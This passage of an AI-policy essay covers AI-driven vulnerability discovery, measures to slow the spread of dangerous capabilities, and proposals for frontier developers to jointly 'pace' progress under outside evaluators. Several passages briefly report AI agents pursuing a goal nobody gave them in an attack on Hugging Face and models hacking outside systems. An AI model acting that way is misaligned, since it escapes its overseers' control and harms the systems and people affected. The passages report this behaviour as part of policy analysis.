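People are the main bottleneck. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and the security firms Anthropic hired had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94% to be real, but that figure includes some that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers won't consider worth fixing. Anthropic has confirmed some flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

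In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own projects and sort through the results themselves. This removes the wait for outside reviewers but gives maintainers more work. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to decide on the other nine. One project can't show how accurate the scanner is in general, but each false alarm takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

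VulnCheck considers the danger exaggerated. It attributes 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of attackers exploiting only two. But Glasswing aimed to find flaws before attackers did, so a low number of attacks would also be expected if it succeeded. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has its own commercial interest in the comparison.

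Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders now have less time to get a patch onto people's computers after writing it, and attackers don't need a model as good as Mythos.

By late October, some people were calling the month "Black October" because of a rush of critical flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, with more people and money going into repairs.

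Glasswing used the head start well to find flaws in open-source software, but much less well to fix them. At three patches a day, another month would have added about 100 patches. Hiring more reviewers and paying maintainers could add more than that, and would also make a longer head start more useful.

### Ways to slow the spread

Governments and developers can try to lengthen the time before others gain a dangerous capability. They have several measures available, but each restricts only one of the routes by which capabilities reach other developers or the public.

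| Measure | Route it narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Training large models on the best chips | Smuggled or rented chips, more efficient training, and downloads of existing models |
| Action against distillation | Training on a closed model's answers | The follower's own research and published methods |
| Security for model weights | Theft of a closed model | Independent discovery, and any model the developer publishes |
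| Limits on open release | Downloading a dangerous model | Releases from countries without such limits, and misuse of closed models |
| Removing dangerous material from training | Getting a dangerous ability as part of a general model | Related skills, and retraining by anyone who has the weights |

**Chip controls.** The United States introduced its first controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. Some experts then thought American AI was at least three years ahead (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). By 2026, most estimates put the lead in months. The controls didn't stop China from catching up, but the gap might have closed further without them. Only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*).

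Toner thinks chip controls can realistically limit who trains the most advanced models but are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear weapons controls worked to some extent because every bomb needs enriched uranium, and that they still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI chips are a similar bottleneck for a company training a frontier model, but much less of one for a criminal running a model someone else has published.

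**Distillation.** A developer can make distillation very difficult by restricting access to a model. Rivals couldn't openly buy millions of answers from Mythos Preview while only selected organisations had it, but Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, became public in June. Anthropic wants the government to act against "industrial-scale" distillation, which it says lets Chinese companies partly get around chip controls. A blanket ban would cause problems for developers, who also use distillation to improve and test their own models. A law aimed at fake accounts and breaches of terms of service would avoid most of these problems, but investigators would still have to prove who was behind the accounts.

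**Security for weights.** Theft could give others a dangerous capability on the first day of the window. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring companies that develop advanced models to protect their weights, regularly test their own defences by attacking them, and work with the government against the most capable thieves. Securing weights restricts legitimate users less than the other measures do, and it protects a model while it is still internal. It wouldn't have delayed GPT-5.5, though, because OpenAI almost certainly didn't need Anthropic's weights to build it.

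The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to the article, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement. It still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

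Hacking skill may be especially hard to remove from a model because it draws on the same understanding of code that makes the model a good programmer. Removal might work better in biology if dangerous work there depends more on specialised facts that developers can leave out. But with an open-weight model, someone who has those facts can try to train them back in.

### The dispute over open-weight models

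Limits on open release are the most contentious of these measures. In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft organised a public letter defending these models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, and that OpenAI joined later.

The signatories argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, since attackers can breach them and the models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many more researchers look for faults and develop safeguards. AISI also recognises that open models let users keep their data private and adapt a model to their needs, and that no company can change or withdraw the model later. Open models can also be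 cheaper. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Anthropic didn't sign. It says it has never supported a ban on open-weight models, and it calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It also thinks that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the ban is unlikely to apply to hackers and terrorists. It instead wants compulsory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed.

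Anthropic disagrees with the signatories about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. It worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with open-weight models, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell the chips or computing services that run them.

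Glasswing gives some support to Anthropic's side, at least for software. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so another powerful model for finding flaws wouldn't remove their main difficulty. That could change if models became good at checking reports and writing patches that maintainers trusted. Defenders without access to Anthropic's restricted models would benefit more from open weights than Glasswing's partners would.

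Toner doesn't want to ban open models either, so the dispute is narrower than a choice between open and closed AI. But she values the present arrangement, in which developers keep the newest capabilities closed and open equivalents follow months or years later. Testing could identify the few models for which that delay matters. A national rule would still not cover models that foreign companies publish, and Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective.

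### Laws that cover only the largest developers

American state laws have so far concentrated on the leading companies. California's SB 53 has required them to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require both from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar Illinois law, SB 315, which adds annual independent audits from 2028.

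Such laws make sense if the largest companies are the first to develop new dangerous capabilities, but the laws protect against any particular danger only temporarily. A smaller company below New York's revenue threshold could match last year's leading model without having to publish a framework. A state may have no practical way to enforce its law against a foreign company that puts model weights online, whatever the company's revenue.

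Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and a government power to block those that fail. A threshold like this would cover smaller companies as well, but a fixed one also loses its hold on a given capability as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for that capability halves at a steady rate, the rule covers it for

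halving time × log₂(compute needed at first / threshold)

The compute needed to train an image classifier to a given level of performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If a dangerous capability followed the same trend and first appeared in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, developers could reproduce it below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 21 months. Distillation could shorten that time, and publishing the weights would let people use the capability at once without training anything.

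Lowering the threshold every year would keep the capability covered, but the law would then apply to more and more developers, most of them making models far behind the frontier. Toner describes this problem with any attempt to control a fixed level of capability. Lawfare points out that rules that apply only at release also miss models that companies use internally, which may pose some of the most serious future risks.

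Laws for the largest developers therefore help most against misuse by giving early warning. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments arrange for these companies to share information about dangerous capabilities and assess what would happen if those capabilities spread. A report made in April, after Mythos, would have described roughly the capabilities of models that anyone could download by November.

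## Slowing down together

Warnings about dangerous capabilities are more useful when people have time to act on them. A developer that slows down alone gains little time, because its rivals carry on. If all the leading developers slowed down together, they would gain much more time, and none would lose its place to another. By the end of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for something like this. It is less clear whether the companies could trust one another to keep to such an agreement or whether a government would have to enforce it.

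### When rivals would hold back from self-interest

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises a "safety threshold" at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

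A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both keep level with the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They discount future profits at a rate r, and racing brings a constant yearly rate of disaster λ. For each dollar a firm now earns per year, its expected future profits are worth

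racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In the full model, the danger can grow as capabilities get further ahead of safety. To account for this, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the changing rate.

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race and by 10% when both pace. Pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile when the effective hazard is at least 10% a year.

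That 10% is also the lowest hazard at which firms would keep to a joint slowdown, but it isn't high enough to rule out a race. For example, when α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the model has three regions.

| Effective hazard | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Race |
| From 10% to 25% a year | Race or pace, depending on what each expects from the other |
| Above 25% a year | Pace, because racing regardless of the other firm no longer pays |

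The 25% boundary, (1 − g)α, is the point at which the leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. By slowing, the leader gives up half of the 50% growth it would get from its own progress. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profits whether or not the leader slows, so β drops out of the calculation.

Between the two boundaries, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. A public commitment or a trusted inspector could help by changing that expectation. Below 10%, the firms wouldn't keep to a joint slowdown, so a government would have to impose one.

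Which region the real industry is in depends largely on how dangerous racing is. In the scenario Gan used, racing labs had a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, or a constant hazard of about 92% a year. With the invented profit figures above, firms that believed this would slow down on their own, while firms that put the chance at 10% over the same period, or about 7% a year, would race. Executives who disagree about the danger could therefore also disagree about whether an agreement is possible. The model counts only lost profits, however, and companies that also cared about harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower risk.

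Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If g rises to 0.8 and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, the boundaries in the example fall from 10% and 25% to 4% and 10%. Starting early also helps, because once capabilities are far enough above the threshold, even firms that would otherwise pace will race. Pacing from there would mean a long period of danger and slow growth before safety caught up.

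### Why hidden models make agreements fragile

Developers often use a new model internally for months before rivals can examine it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between the completion of a model and its release. Suppose both firms pace, and each will race permanently if it catches the other cheating. A firm that cheats can race for the whole delay before its rival notices. With a six-month delay and g at 0.5, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The cheating firm can keep that lead because its rival can't go faster than full speed.

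Pacing survives only if the delay is short enough to make cheating unprofitable. For the example above, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 30% a year, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which firms still pace |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | None |
| 11% a year | 4 months |
| 12% a year | 8 months |
| 15% a year | 22 months |

OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. In this example, a delay that long would make a pacing agreement unsustainable at a hazard of 11% but not at 12%. At a hazard above 25%, firms can sustain the agreement however long the delay.

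In the Armstrong model, knowing a rival's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, but teams choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and the threat of a response deters them from breaking a joint slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help rivals learn about a breach sooner, before the model's release.

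### From the July statement to Amodei's plans

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from the July 2026 statement by employees of the leading developers. The statement had 1,386 signatories by mid-September. They asked only for help building the tools to slow down, so people could sign without agreeing that the slowdown should start immediately.

Amodei went further in September and wrote that developers had to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the attack on Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the slower pace he proposed, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and secure each model, and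 outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, to its models, training and safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

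Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon said they supported pacing.

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. According to the details Lifland quotes, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block internal training and use as well as public releases. Pacing would mean stopping models that reached certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

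The speed limit would be a longer, compulsory version of the waiting period that Anthropic is trying. It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without human understanding. Waiting would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next.

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if it lasted throughout the takeoff. The legal version would delay it by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that it covered every small improvement from January 2027.

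Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a reasonable description of the commercial risk to Anthropic, but the pause would hardly delay dangerous capabilities because other research continues in the meantime. Its main benefit would have to come from the extra security and alignment work.

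Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one morning and investors were also learning about the proposed law, but it doesn't suggest that they punish a company for a short delay.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

OpenAI's proposal began with a measurement. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits and suggested perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It comes from the pretraining loss:

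loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Developers would each adopt the same limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

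A limit based on perplexity would have an advantage over a limit on compute. An employee of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company could stay under a compute limit and still make a much better model, but a better pretrained model would have lower perplexity.

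On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

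The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers really have to stop when they can't demonstrate safety. But OpenAI hasn't published any numbers for the limits, and the proposal wouldn't restrain anyone if each company could decide for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

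Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

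A limit on pretraining loss would have treated DeepSeek-R1 as no better than the pretrained model it was built from, although R1 was far better at mathematics. Developers under such a limit could move their compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning and keep improving their models. A workable limit would therefore need to combine loss with tests of finished models, even though those tests become less able to distinguish between models as scores approach 100%.

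### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The widest agreement so far doesn't limit speed at all. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is broader than it sounds, because Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

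| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes problems |

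The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulations, though it leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei's description fits better if the goal is to slow down, because a company could put all four layers in place and still develop models as fast as it liked. The outside evaluators could still be useful in a later agreement on pace, since much of the checking would be the same.

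### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay better models for six months, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, and safety would not be an easy defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to poor work that endangered the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

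Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The simplest solution is a law that sets the pace for everyone, because companies then wouldn't need a private agreement. Congress could also exempt specified safety agreements from antitrust law.

Until then, each company can act separately. Anthropic did this with its waiting period, and each developer would adopt Pachocki's limits individually. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also pace themselves without a contract, each because it has seen the other do so and expects it to continue. Separate decisions carry less legal risk than an agreement, but executives who discussed them in detail beforehand could still face legal trouble. A common testing standard would probably also be easier to defend than a common release date, since companies could meet it at different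 speeds.

### Checking that others have slowed down

A joint slowdown needs some way to find out whether a company is cheating. Inspectors would want to know three things that release dates don't reveal: how much compute the company devotes to research, what its best internal model can do, and whether it is using that model to build the next one.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has published its own figures, and it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor them. Without such evaluators, rivals would have to trust the company's numbers, and a company that was cheating would have a strong reason to falsify them.

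Openness also reveals information to competitors. Pachocki accepts that publishing OpenAI's perplexity gives them a clearer picture of where the company stands. Evaluators who see everything but report only whether a company is following the rules would reduce this problem. They would need the right to report a breach without the company's permission, and rivals would have to trust their judgement without seeing the evidence.

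Waiting periods are hard to verify, even for an evaluator inside the company. The evaluator can see whether the company has trained a successor, but engineers might also ask a new model for advice or use it to tidy up research code. Anthropic's 14-day trial could help show which uses of a new model a waiting period should rule out.

Inspections between countries would probably focus on chips and large data centres, which are harder to hide than software. Like fixed compute thresholds in law, these inspections would become less reliable over time, because the compute needed to train a model with given capabilities falls. If a dangerous model needs ten times as much compute as the smallest training run inspectors can detect, and the compute it needs halves every nine months, a hidden run could produce the same model after about 30 months.

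Better detection would extend that period, as would slower progress in research on efficiency. Limits that cover only large training runs don't restrict that research. An agreement that also slowed it would last longer, but research is much harder for a foreign inspector to monitor than large training runs.

### China and other followers

The most common objection is that China won't stop. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the conclusion as "We can't pause." If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, Chinese companies would eventually take the lead.

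The size of the lead determines how long a slowdown can last. Suppose the follower advances as fast as the leaders used to, and the leaders slow to a fraction g of that speed. The follower catches up after

lead / (1 − g)

A follower that is six months behind and keeps going at full speed catches up in six months if the leaders stop completely, 12 months if they go at half speed and 30 months if they go at 80% of full speed. In each case, the leaders are by then six months behind where they would otherwise have been, so they can choose how to spread out the delay but can't make it longer than their lead without falling behind the follower.

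That changes if followers depend on the leaders, because slowing the American frontier would then slow the Chinese one too. In Gan's scenario, a six-month lead then lasts about a year after the leader stops, twice as long as it otherwise would. The gain would be smaller if the lead is only three months, as some estimates for 2026 suggest, or if Chinese companies depend less on American models than Gan assumes.

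These calculations only partly support Bessent's conclusion. A small slowdown, such as pacing American models more carefully for a few months, would use up little of the lead and wouldn't put China ahead. An American slowdown lasting many years would put China ahead unless China joined it or the United States found a way to slow China too.

Amodei supports talks with China on safety and welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with Beijing for reporting incidents, but also wants tighter controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

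Export controls and a joint slowdown could undermine each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that wants to slow down lets its rival catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. Export controls are meant to stop China from catching up. If the United States asked China to slow down while working to preserve an American lead, it would be asking China to accept second place. China might still agree if it feared a catastrophe enough, or if the United States offered something else in return.

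Other followers could also undermine an agreement. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down, Meta, xAI or Amazon could catch up, which would give them a reason to stay out of the agreement. A US law could cover these companies as soon as they reached the frontier, which is a major advantage over a pact between today's leaders.

### Whether pacing would protect incumbents

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. The concern is plausible. Developers earn much of a model's revenue before rivals catch up, so a joint slowdown would let each model earn money for longer while the companies spent less on replacing it. Audits and embedded evaluators would also burden a newcomer more than a company worth a trillion dollars.

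The current leaders have a financial interest in some of their proposals. Anthropic would benefit from action against distillation and from export controls, which mostly hurt its Chinese rivals. But Amodei also opposes using federal law to stop states from passing stricter rules in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with regulations. A company that mainly wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Horowitz also has a financial interest, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups.

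Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting developers far from the frontier and letting an independent agency set the pace. The leaders' gains would then be a side effect of the rule, and a tax could recover some of them. Limits chosen by the leading companies themselves would be much more worrying.

### Whether voluntary measures are enough

Basu notes that on the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is an argument against self-regulation, because an internal team can find a problem and still fail to stop it if executives don't want to listen. The accord's independent board committees could help, but each company appoints its own board, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring the auditors.

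Amodei defends voluntary action by arguing that good practices spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

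The AI Futures Project supports the risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, but thinks the plan is far too weak. Lifland wants a waiting period longer than 90 days, though the group would prefer a pause. The group also disagrees with Amodei about what to limit. Under Amodei's plan, officials would judge whether safety had kept up with each new level of capability. Lifland warns that people will dispute these judgements because the science of assessing the risks is immature, but he still thinks governments should be able to make them.

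His group prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could count compute more easily than they could judge whether a model was safe, and a cap would slow work on internal models before anyone had proved them dangerous. It would also slow harmless research, and efficiency gains would weaken it unless regulators kept lowering it. Amodei's thresholds would let developers move quickly when their safety work was going well, but regulators would have to recognise a dangerous model in time. Even experts with inside access can disagree about whether a company has reached a threshold, as METR and Anthropic have over automated research.
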